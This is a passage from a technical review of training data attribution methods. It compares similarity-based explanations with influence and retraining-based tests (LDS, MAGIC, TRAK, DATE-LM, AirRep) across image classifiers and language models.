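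*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed attribution scores from random, untrained networks and found that they were still informative when checked against the results of retraining. This was especially true of scores from TRAK, which improved when it averaged over more random networks. Some agreement between trained and random networks may therefore reflect real structure in the data and the architecture. It would help to compare two networks trained from different random starts. If their HD-Explain rankings agree with each other no more than they agree with a random network's, the ranking doesn't reflect anything that networks reliably learn in training.

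The test should also include the retrieval experiment, with plain pixel distance and latent cosine among the baselines. If HD-Explain with random parameters still found the originals of over 80 percent of the noisy copies, the published hit rate would not be evidence that it uses the trained model. Flipped images would be a better test, because pixel distance can't easily match them to their originals and a network has to learn that an image and its mirror image belong together.

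## Whether the examples caused the prediction

An explanation can fit the test point and depend on the trained model, yet still include examples that made no difference to the prediction. A removal test checks this directly by deleting the top-ranked training examples, retraining the model, and measuring how the test point's loss or predicted label changes. If the examples mattered, deleting them should change the prediction more than deleting the same number of random examples.

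### Removing the nearest neighbours

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) ran this test on nearest neighbours in latent space in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*. They trained a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. For each of 500 test images, they deleted the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images most similar to it, measured by cosine similarity in the last layer, and retrained from scratch. They chose the last layer because neighbours there agreed best with the network. For 99.8 percent of MNIST test images and 88 percent of CIFAR-10 ones, the closest training image had the label that the network predicted.

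They also tested influence functions, but on a smaller scale to save computation. They used 100 test images, searched for influential examples among only 1,000 training images, and froze every layer except the last. Each cell below gives the average change in the test loss, then the percentage of test images whose predicted label changed.

| Images deleted | MNIST, neighbours | MNIST, influence | CIFAR-10, neighbours | CIFAR-10, influence |
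|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 / 0.8 | −0.0002 / 0 | −0.41 / 21.2 | −0.43 / 23 |
| 5 | 0.019 / 0.6 | 0.0001 / 0 | −0.45 / 23.2 | −0.35 / 19 |
| 10 | 0.029 / 1.0 | −0.0002 / 0 | −0.34 / 22.8 | −0.45 / 22 |
| 15 | 0.024 / 0.6 | −0.0002 / 0 | −0.08 / 23.4 | −0.54 / 19 |
| 20 | 0.034 / 0.8 | −0.0002 / 0 | −0.53 / 19.5 | −0.48 / 21 |

On MNIST, deleting neighbours raised the average loss slightly, but much of the rise came from a few test images. Deleting five neighbours raised the loss on one image by 11.1, enough on its own to produce the whole average increase.

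On CIFAR-10, deleting the neighbours lowered the loss for about 70 percent of the test images, although it should have raised the loss if the neighbours had supported the predictions. About a fifth of the predicted labels changed, both when Yadav and Chaudhuri deleted one image and when they deleted twenty. A single image out of 50,000 is unlikely to decide that many predictions. Retraining is a more likely cause, because a retrained network differs from the original even when the data stay the same. The fall in average loss suggests that the original network was also worse than most of its replacements.

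Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images held enough information to make up for the missing ones. Deleting random images as a control would have helped separate these explanations, but they don't report doing so.

The comparison with influence functions is also weak. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain, on average, only 2 percent of CIFAR-10's most influential ones. Yadav and Chaudhuri think this may be why the two methods had similar results. If so, the result is also discouraging for nearest neighbours, because deleting them changed about as many labels as deleting images found by a search that had missed most of the influential ones.

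### Why the effect of one example is hard to see

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a different seed produces a different network. Suppose that deleting one example raises a test point's loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the example and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.14, fourteen times the effect. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Repeating this for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take about 40 million more runs.

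Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

(f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the output of the retrained model and E is the average over seeds. A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the training data.

Researchers can deal with this variation by averaging over many seeds, which shows how the training procedure usually responds to a change in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom instead use the same seed for every run, so that only the data change. This shows how one particular model would have turned out if trained on different data, which matters when a model already in use makes a mistake.

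### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting many examples at once also makes the effect easier to see. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this to test all of a method's relevance scores together:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output for the test point.
3. Predict each output by adding up the relevance scores of the examples in that subset.
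4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Researchers then average the result over many test points. A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions are unrelated to the results. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used 100 subsets, each containing half the training data. They trained five networks per subset, averaged their outputs, and scored 2,000 test points.

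The ridge model is small enough to show the calculation, which here uses every subset of two examples from the variant where A's label is 1.55 and C's is 3.15. The test point is again at x = 3.

| Training subset | Actual output | Sum of dot products | Sum of influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.78 | 9 | 0.11 |
| A and C | 3.00 | 12 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 2.88 | 15 | 0.09 |

Similarity correctly ranks the subset with the lowest output, influence correctly ranks the one with the highest, and each method swaps the other two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.5, while the exact leave-one-out effects would have a correlation of 1. Three subsets are far too few for a real comparison.

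Leaving out many examples at once makes seed noise less of a problem. In the earlier illustration, suppose that each of the 50,000 examples shifts the loss by 0.01, half of them up and half down, and that the effects add. Training on random halves of the data then produces losses with a standard deviation of about 1.1, eleven times the variation between seeds. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the LDS of every method they tested dropped sharply when each subset left out only one example.

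The LDS tests sums over thousands of examples. These sums can be accurate even if the three examples that a user sees are in the wrong order, so a removal test of the top examples is still useful. The LDS also does not measure scale. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predictions from TRAK and from influence functions with EK-FAC, they had to rescale the predictions, which were not of the right order of magnitude.

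### How similarity does in these tests

Park and colleagues included latent similarity among their baselines. They took the dot product of two examples' representations and made it negative if the labels differed, because plain similarity can't show that a training example counted against a prediction. They concluded that neither similarity nor the older influence estimates could meaningfully predict the results of retraining large networks. The influence functions they tested used only the last layer.

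Another experiment shows how much TRAK's performance depends on the features it uses. TRAK normally compares compressed parameter gradients, and with these it had an LDS of 0.413 on CIFAR-10. Replacing the gradients with latent representations lowered the LDS to 0.120. The second version kept the rest of TRAK's formula, including its correction for curvature and its weights for training examples, so 0.120 is not the score of a plain similarity search.

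Bae, Lin and colleagues added influence functions with EK-FAC and their own method, SOURCE, to the comparison. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments, treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each, and estimates how an example's effect carries through the later segments. With a single segment, the result is close to a damped influence function.

For CIFAR-10, 20 networks were trained on each of 100 random halves of the data. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Averaging scores over ten separately trained models helped TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE in particular. In a removal test on 100 test images that the original networks had classified correctly, deleting SOURCE's top-ranked training examples caused more misclassifications than deleting those chosen by latent similarity, TracIn, TRAK or influence functions.

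Park and colleagues ran a removal test on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training examples that an attribution method ranked highest, less than 0.5 percent of the data. They retrained the model and measured how far the similarity between the representations of the image and the caption had fallen, averaged over ten runs. They expressed the fall as a fraction of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles for all pairs.

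Deleting the examples TRAK selected lowered the similarity by 0.36, and deleting the nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11. Deleting the examples TracIn selected had no significant effect. Similar examples therefore seem to matter somewhat to what the model learns, though much less than the ones TRAK finds. TracIn's result shows that a method that uses parameter gradients doesn't necessarily rank examples by their causal effect better than a similarity search does.

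### MAGIC and the present state

MAGIC computes the influence function through the actual training run, without assuming that training reached a minimum. It gives each training example a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss at every step. If each training step is differentiable, the test output is a differentiable function of these weights. MAGIC works backwards from the test output with the chain rule, adding up how each weight affected the output through each step. To predict the output after deleting a group of examples, it subtracts their derivatives from the original output.

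Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and deleted random sets of 1 percent of the images. Their method, MAGIC, had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Their comparison included TRAK and EK-FAC but no similarity method. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier TRAK scores, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed and deleted far less data. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are deleted, because it uses a linear approximation around the original model.

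Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 for this network. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as much compute as training, but that amount stays roughly constant as the number of test points grows. MAGIC needs a separate pass for each test point, so 500 predictions would take about 125 hours.

Training also has to respond smoothly to the weights, so doubling a small change in a weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and finding a version that does can take work. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data on those first steps.

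Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ten seeds and 500 test images, using 300 retrained models for each share of deleted data. They also tried to use fewer passes. Because derivatives add, a single pass can compute the scores for a weighted combination of test images, and a further calculation estimates each image's scores from those combinations.

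| Method | Backward passes through training | LDS, 1% deleted | LDS, 5% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Of the two new methods, SPELL chooses combinations that give every test image equal importance, while MAGE prioritizes reproducing the largest influence scores. With 100 passes, MAGE reproduced the full table of influence scores with a relative error of only 16 percent, but it predicted the results of retraining slightly worse than random combinations did. A few test images with very large scores can dominate the overall error, so a low error can hide inaccurate scores for the rest. Accurate causal scores for many predictions therefore still require a lot of computation, even for a small image network.

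Chen and colleagues included no similarity method either. The evidence against using similarity to infer cause comes from the comparisons with TRAK and SOURCE. Those results are consistent enough that a similarity score needs support from retraining before anyone treats it as causal.

### Finding wrong labels

Sarvmaili and colleagues report no test of removing HD-Explain's top examples and no comparison with retraining, such as LDS. Their closest test is the search for planted wrong labels described earlier, in which they ranked training images by self-score. HD-Explain did poorly in that search, but HD-Explain* did well.

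The formula suggests why the two versions differ. With an RBF kernel, an image's score with itself is

κ(a, a) = 2γD + ‖∇ₓ log f(x)_y‖² + ‖log f(x)‖²

Only the middle term depends on the image's label. The last term grows as the network becomes more confident. It is 746 if the network gives one class a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, but 76 if that class has a probability of 0.5. An image can therefore rank highly just because the network is confident about it.

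HD-Explain* takes the gradient in the middle term in latent space, where it directly measures disagreement between the label and the prediction. HD-Explain passes the same gradient back through the earlier layers to the pixels, so the gradient's length also depends on how sensitive those layers are around the image, which may obscure the disagreement.

A method's success at finding wrong labels isn't evidence that it identifies which examples caused a prediction, because it only has to detect that an example conflicts with the model. The ranking of training examples used to find wrong labels involves no test point, so it can't show which predictions, if any, an example affected.

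For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, and only one training example uses the second. That example has inputs (0, 1) and a label of 5 that should be 0. With the same penalty as in the ridge example, the second weight and the residual are both 2.5, so the labeling error is easy to spot. But deleting the example doesn't change the output for a test point at (3, 0), because that output doesn't use the second weight.

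Sarvmaili and colleagues call finding wrong labels a side benefit of HD-Explain and don't claim that it is practical for real applications. Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that the link between tasks like this and predicting the results of retraining is often unclear.

HD-Explain would have particular difficulty with the LDS. In the earlier worked example, it gave a positive score to a training example of the opposite class, although training on that example made the predicted class less probable. The LDS adds up these scores, so it would count the example as support. Reversing the sign when labels differ, as Park and colleagues did for latent similarity, would be a simple fix, but it would produce a different method.

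### Whether a similarity method has to be causal

Defenders of similarity methods can reply that they never claimed to identify causes. Sarvmaili and colleagues write in an appendix that they "only aim to extract training data points that are similar to the test sample". By that standard, a removal test is inappropriate, and C, the closest match in the original ridge example, is a good answer.

Influence estimates often fail the causal test in deep networks. Park and colleagues compared several methods with datamodels, which are scores fitted to the outputs of up to 300,000 retrained CIFAR-10 networks. Correlation with the datamodels was 0.03 for last-layer influence functions, 0.00 for TracIn and 0.26 for TRAK. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) compares gradient-based scores with the measured effects of training a finished model further.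 Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and on SST-2, a text dataset, than on tabular data.

MAGIC weakens this second reply because it shows that influence scores can be accurate in a deep network when someone can rerun the training. The reply still applies to users who have only the finished model. But even for them, if an influence estimate fails, that is no reason to think that similar examples caused the prediction.

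Critics object that similarity methods "lack a connection to the counterfactual", as Bae, Lin and colleagues put it. They can add that "the model predicted this because of these examples" sounds causal, whatever the method's designers intended. A reader may conclude that the prediction would have been different without the examples, and an engineer may delete them to try to correct a mistake. User studies could measure how often people read these explanations this way, but retraining experiments can't.

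The wording of the HD-Explain paper supports the critics' concern. Sarvmaili and colleagues describe a few training points as having "a strong influence on a particular prediction", based on kernel values alone. They also warn that relying too heavily on such explanations could create "a false sense of interpretability". Labelling the list "similar training images" would be easy and would make readers less likely to mistake it for a list of causes.

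## Similarity and influence compared in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the log-probability of the answer is −0.11 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −2.41. The parameter gradient for this answer is the sum of the gradients for all three tokens, so it reflects the answer's layout and wording as well as its facts.

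Retraining is also less practical as a check. The linear datamodeling score requires hundreds of retrained models, which *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes as infeasible for larger language models. Researchers therefore often study fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. They also test attribution methods on practical tasks, such as finding harmful training examples.

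### What a Stein kernel on text would need

HD-Explain uses the derivative of a log-probability with respect to the input. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word cannot change by a small amount in the same sense. Software can instead differentiate with respect to the vector that the model assigns to each token. However, a small step away from the vector for "cat" rarely reaches another token's vector, so the derivative describes inputs that never occur.

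The kernel would also have to compare texts of different lengths. HD-Explain's label vector has one entry for each possible output, so it would become too long to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two-token answers alone would require 2.5 billion entries.

Language models can assign a probability to a whole text, so they supply the input density that an image classifier lacks. The method of Yang and colleagues for discrete variables could then replace each derivative with a comparison between the text's probability and its probability after one token changes. This would take roughly one extra forward pass per token. The method would arrange the vocabulary in a circle, in arbitrary order, and swap each token for its neighbour. Most swaps would produce nonsense, so the ratio of the new probability to the original would be close to zero at nearly every position, whatever the text, and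 the model would contribute little to the comparison.

HD-Explain* would be easier to adapt to language models because it starts from latent representations. It could treat each next token as a label, but it would need a rule for combining the scores for different positions.

Sarvmaili and colleagues tested HD-Explain on images and synthetic points. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods, but neither it nor the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues included a Stein kernel. These results therefore don't show how well a Stein kernel would work on text.

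### Comparing two texts

Three kinds of similarity are common in this field:

- **Representation similarity** uses the language model's own last-layer activations. The model computes one vector per token, so the user has to reduce these to a single vector for each text. Rep-Sim takes the vector of the last token, which can reflect everything before it, and compares texts by cosine. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens, and RDS+ uses an average that gives different weights to different positions.
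- **External embeddings** come from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. They do not depend on the model whose output needs explaining.
- **Word overlap** ignores meaning. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, gives more weight to rare words.

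Many comparisons use LESS as their gradient-based method. Xia and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to select data for fine-tuning. It relies on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while the original parameters stay fixed, so the gradients have far fewer entries. LESS rescales the gradients as the Adam optimizer does during training, compresses them by random projection and compares them by cosine similarity. It doesn't use the inverse Hessian. The full method combines several checkpoints, but Jiao and colleagues used one.

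### Filtering harmful training data

DATE-LM is a benchmark with three tasks: filtering harmful examples, tracing facts and selecting training data. For filtering, Jiao and colleagues mixed between 66 and 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, with a separate test for each of three collections of unsafe examples. They used each attribution method to score every training example against 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same collection and averaged the scores, so the test concerns a type of behaviour rather than a single prediction.

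The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in a ranking, precision is the share of the examples so far that are unsafe, and recall is the share of all unsafe examples found so far. The area is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, and about 0.01 or less for a random order.

In the homogeneous setting, the safe examples are all ordinary conversations. The heterogeneous setting adds 66 to 121 examples of harmful requests with safe responses, such as refusals. Developers include such examples to make models safer, so a filter should keep them. The table gives the average score over the three collections, with the homogeneous setting first.

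| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | Not run |

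Rep-Sim was almost perfect on the largest model in the homogeneous setting. But the reference examples and the hidden unsafe examples came from the same collection, so a method could do well just by matching the collection's style or subject.

Adding safe responses to harmful requests removed that shortcut. A method that ranked the unsafe examples and the added safe ones above the ordinary conversations, but mixed the two groups at random, would score about 0.45 on average, because about 45 percent of the examples in those groups are unsafe. Rep-Sim's score of 0.585 is only moderately better. On one collection, ToxicChat, it scored 0.602, and the random method would have scored about 0.60.

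LESS's average score fell below 0.45 on the largest model, but its results varied widely between collections. It scored 0.744 on XSTest-response, ahead of Rep-Sim's 0.638, but only 0.114 on JailbreakBench. Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, scored almost the same in both settings (0.827 and 0.817). Such a classifier is the more reliable choice for someone who only wants to remove harmful text.

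A method can also be better at detecting unsafe examples but worse at finding the ones that made the model unsafe. In the homogeneous setting, Jiao and colleagues took each of four methods in turn, removed the 30 examples it ranked highest, retrained the models and asked GPT-4o to judge their answers. Removing the examples ranked highest by LESS led to the lowest rate of fully harmful answers for all nine combinations of model and collection. With Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest-response, Rep-Sim scored 0.999 at detecting unsafe examples and LESS scored 0.615, but the rate of fully harmful answers was 80 percent after removing Rep-Sim's examples and 72 percent after removing LESS's.

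Some of the differences may be noise. On JailbreakBench, the same model gave harmful answers 74 percent of the time when trained without the examples Rep-Sim selected, compared with 60 percent when trained on all the unsafe examples. The averages are over five rounds of generating answers, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. But LESS came first nine times out of nine, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

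### Tracing facts to training text

The factual task shows a larger difference between retrieval and removal. Jiao and colleagues chose 20 pairs of names or terms and replaced one with the other in half of the relevant training statements, such as changing "Italy" to "Canada" in a statement about where a cheese was created. After fine-tuning, the model sometimes repeated the substitution in answers to new questions, as with an answer that placed an Italian businessman's death in Canada. The attribution method had to find the altered statements behind these false answers.

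Recall@50 is the share of those statements that appear in a method's top 50. A separate test measured how often the model still gave the false answers after being retrained without each method's top ten examples per altered name. In the table, a higher first number and a lower second number are better.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 / 0.179 | 0.236 / 0.222 | 0.313 / 0.273 |
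| Rep-Sim | 0.376 / 0.133 | 0.552 / 0.283 | 0.625 / 0.202 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 / 0.127 | 0.584 / 0.102 | 0.626 / 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.500 / 0.124 | 0.573 / 0.148 | 0.491 / 0.230 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 / 0.170 | 0.465 / 0.241 | 0.226 / 0.325 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, Rep-Sim and the gradient cosine retrieved almost the same share of the altered statements, so a comparison based on retrieval alone would rate them equally good. But after the retrieved statements were removed and the model was retrained, it still gave 20 percent of the false answers with Rep-Sim and only 1 percent with the gradient cosine.

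The second numbers overstate the effect of removal. The original model had answered every test question falsely in all five attempts, so retraining on the full dataset would probably have lowered the rate too. A random-removal control would have measured that drop. It doesn't affect comparisons between methods, since they all benefit from it.

An older benchmark, FTRACE, provides an even clearer case. Its supporting statements share many words with the questions, which suits BM25. With Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 found 87 percent of the supporting statements in its top 50, and LESS found under 4 percent. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model answered 29 percent of the questions correctly without LESS's examples and 39 percent without BM25's. LESS seems to have found text that the model depended on, even though little of it stated the relevant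 facts. These results support Madsen and colleagues' decision not to claim that retrieved passages caused their model's output.

### Selecting data for training

Choosing training data tests attribution less directly, because a dataset's usefulness depends on how its examples work together. For pre-training, Jiao and colleagues used each method to select a tenth of a million web documents. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the selection for 200 steps and averaged its accuracy over seven tests. When the model had already trained for 30,000 steps, random selection gave 49.83 percent, Rep-Sim gave 50.23, and BM25 and the gradient cosine both gave 50.26. A simple classifier of educational value did best, at 50.63. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by up to 0.1, so the experiment can't rank Rep-Sim, BM25 and the gradient cosine. The whole process took 11 times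 as much compute as ordinary training with the gradient cosine, 4.3 times as much with Rep-Sim and about the same amount with BM25.

For fine-tuning, 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples were chosen to improve Llama-3.1-8B on one test at a time: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics or BBH for reasoning.

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
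| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Rep-Sim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS was designed for this task but did no better than random selection on any of the three tests. RDS+ did best on two, but the three random runs differed by 1 to 1.5 points on each test, so only its lead on MMLU is convincing. The results support using representation similarity to choose training data, especially since it needs less compute, but they provide little evidence about whether it identifies the causes of a particular answer.

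### Different rankings, similar results

Schoenegger and Roth compared the rankings themselves instead of their success at a task. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they applied 12 methods to 1,000 random training texts. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used external embeddings and three used word overlap.

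For each test point, they computed the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of methods. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. They also took random pairs of training texts and tried to predict from one method's scores which text another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods in the same family. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy. The methods formed similar groups for all the models and datasets.

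The low correlations seem hard to reconcile with the similar results on many tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods may agree on which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings have a low correlation. They did not test this, and their measure gives it little support. Their predictor has a single weight for each test point, so it can only keep one method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75 percent therefore means that the two methods put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order, or about three quarters in the opposite order. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it would be about 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods must agree on some test points and nearly reverse each other on others.

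A simpler explanation is that many tasks depend on a small part of the ranking. Suppose a dataset contains 100 unsafe examples and 10,000 harmless ones, and two methods both rank the unsafe examples first but order the examples within each group randomly and independently. Both would get a perfect score for filtering, yet their rank correlation would be only about 0.03, and they would agree on the order of just 51 percent of pairs. Comparing methods on 1,000 random texts mostly measures how they order examples that hardly matter to the test point. Methods can also reach the same average score by succeeding on different test points.

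Users can save compute by shortlisting examples with another method before running a gradient method, but if the two methods disagree near the top of the ranking, the shortlist may leave out examples that the gradient method would have chosen. Schoenegger and Roth recommend shortlisting with a method from the same family that needs less compute.

Examples of the nearest texts under different methods showed that BM25 often matched instructions repeated across many examples, such as a request to answer as a certain character. Gradients, last-token states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. These texts have different subjects, but in both the model is doing something other than solving a task.

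### Answer format in gradients

These groupings could mean that gradients respond more to the form of an answer than to its subject. Xia and colleagues had claimed that LESS selects examples of the reasoning skills a task needs, rather than examples that only share its surface form. Ordinary datasets can't settle the question because subject and format often go together in them. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, are usually multiple-choice.

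Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content by rewriting questions. They put five benchmarks, including school mathematics, general knowledge and program execution, into seven answer formats each. Two formats asked for a binary judgment such as true or false, four asked for a choice among four options, with the options labeled differently in each format, and one asked for JSON. They computed gradients for 64 examples from each of the 35 datasets and measured the average cosine similarity between the datasets' gradients.

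Gradients vary within a dataset, which lowers the average cosine between datasets even if their underlying directions match. The team corrected for this by dividing the between-dataset average by the square root of the product of the two within-dataset averages. For example, if both within-dataset averages are 0.2 and the between-dataset average is 0.08, the corrected value is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

The corrected cosine between different benchmarks with the same answer format was about 0.4. Between versions of the same benchmark in two different classes of format, it was about 0, no higher than between datasets that shared neither questions nor format. The pattern held for eight models from four families and at every stage of training examined. Shared answer words can't fully explain it, because the cosines were computed without the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back.

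They then examined the data that LESS had selected in its original study. Examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the full dataset. Examples with step-by-step reasoning were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH.

This is good evidence against reading a high gradient cosine as a sign of shared knowledge or skill, but weaker evidence against gradients as measures of influence. Training on multiple-choice answers may make a model better at multiple-choice tests, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improves scores. But a user who asks why a model outputs a certain fact learns little about that fact from a list of unrelated questions with one-letter answers. The experiment didn't measure representation similarity, so it doesn't show that similarity methods avoid this problem.

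### Choosing a few examples to show

Most of these tests use long rankings, but a person can read only a few examples. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measures how well a small set of training examples represents one test point. It rebuilds the test point's gradient as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, with no negative weights, much as SimplEx rebuilds a latent representation. It reports accuracy in decibels, where 0 means the examples do no better than estimating every entry of the gradient as zero, and each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error.

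One study fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and explained the models' predictions on 1,000 test examples by selecting from about 87,000 training examples. Ten randomly selected examples scored −2.6 decibels. The ten most influential examples according to either LESS or DataInf, an approximation to influence functions, scored between −22 and −23. The top ten by BM25 scored 22.2.

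These numbers need careful interpretation because the score depends on gradient length. At −22.5 decibels, the squared error is about 180 times the squared length of the test gradient, so the weighted average of the selected gradients must be roughly 12 times as long as the test gradient. The weights have to add up to 1, so the calculation can't shrink a set of long gradients by giving them all small weights. Dependence on length also explains why the least influential examples scored close to 0, better than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as a sign that such examples are less likely to disturb the prediction, but short gradients alone would produce the same result, since their average is close to zero.

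BM25's score is surprisingly high, with an error under 1 percent, which suggests that the dataset contains near copies of at least some test examples. LESS uses gradient cosines and should find near copies too, so it is odd that it did so badly. Schoenegger and Roth do not determine the cause.

They also tested whether one further training step on the selected examples made the model's original answer more likely. The correlation between this effect and the reconstruction score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 for selections that scored above 0. They say that a high score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. The study therefore gives a reason to show users examples with similar wording, but not to call those examples causes.

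The proposed selection method also reduces repetition. It starts from the 100 highest-ranked examples and balances each one's influence against how well the selected set represents the others. This raised BM25's score to 30 decibels but improved the gradient methods by only a few decibels, leaving them far below random selection.

### Training a similarity measure to predict influence

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, tried to combine the speed of similarity with the accuracy of influence. Their method, AirRep, starts with a text-embedding model of 30 million parameters and trains it on the results of actual fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, separately on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples, and measured each resulting model's loss on held-out examples. They then trained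 AirRep to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss, leaving out pairs with nearly equal losses because random variation in fine-tuning could have decided their order.

AirRep scores a training example against a test point by taking the dot product of their embeddings. This score is still a kernel, but the effects of training determine which texts count as similar. For a group of training examples, AirRep takes a weighted average in which examples with large positive or negative scores count more. If two examples score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the group scores 1.76, whereas a plain average would be 1.

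The evaluation used the linear datamodeling score on four datasets that AirRep had not been trained on, with the same small language model. LoGra, which LoRIF later made smaller, compresses gradients and applies a curvature correction.

| Method | Numbers per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer states | 896 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
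| Embedding model before training | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| LESS | 8,196 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Training more than tripled the embedding model's average score. Last-layer similarity was almost useless, as in the LoRIF experiments. AirRep's lead over LoGra came mainly from Alpaca and SafeRLHF, and the two methods scored almost the same on FLAN and Tulu.

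The comparison is fair about the data, but it favours AirRep because AirRep, unlike the gradient methods, was trained on almost the same quantity that the evaluation measures, the loss of Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning on random subsets. AirRep's average score of 0.26 still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the score doesn't test the few examples that a user would see.

AirRep does much of its computation in advance. With two passes over each subset, the 10,000 runs processed about 20 million training examples. Measuring every model's loss on 10,000 held-out examples required another 100 million forward passes. If a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a full training step, a gradient method could use the same compute to process roughly 50 million examples with the same model. After this preparation, AirRep is about 80 times as fast as the gradient methods and needs far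 less storage. Sun and colleagues report that the faster scoring can make up for the initial computation, but this requires a great deal of text to score.

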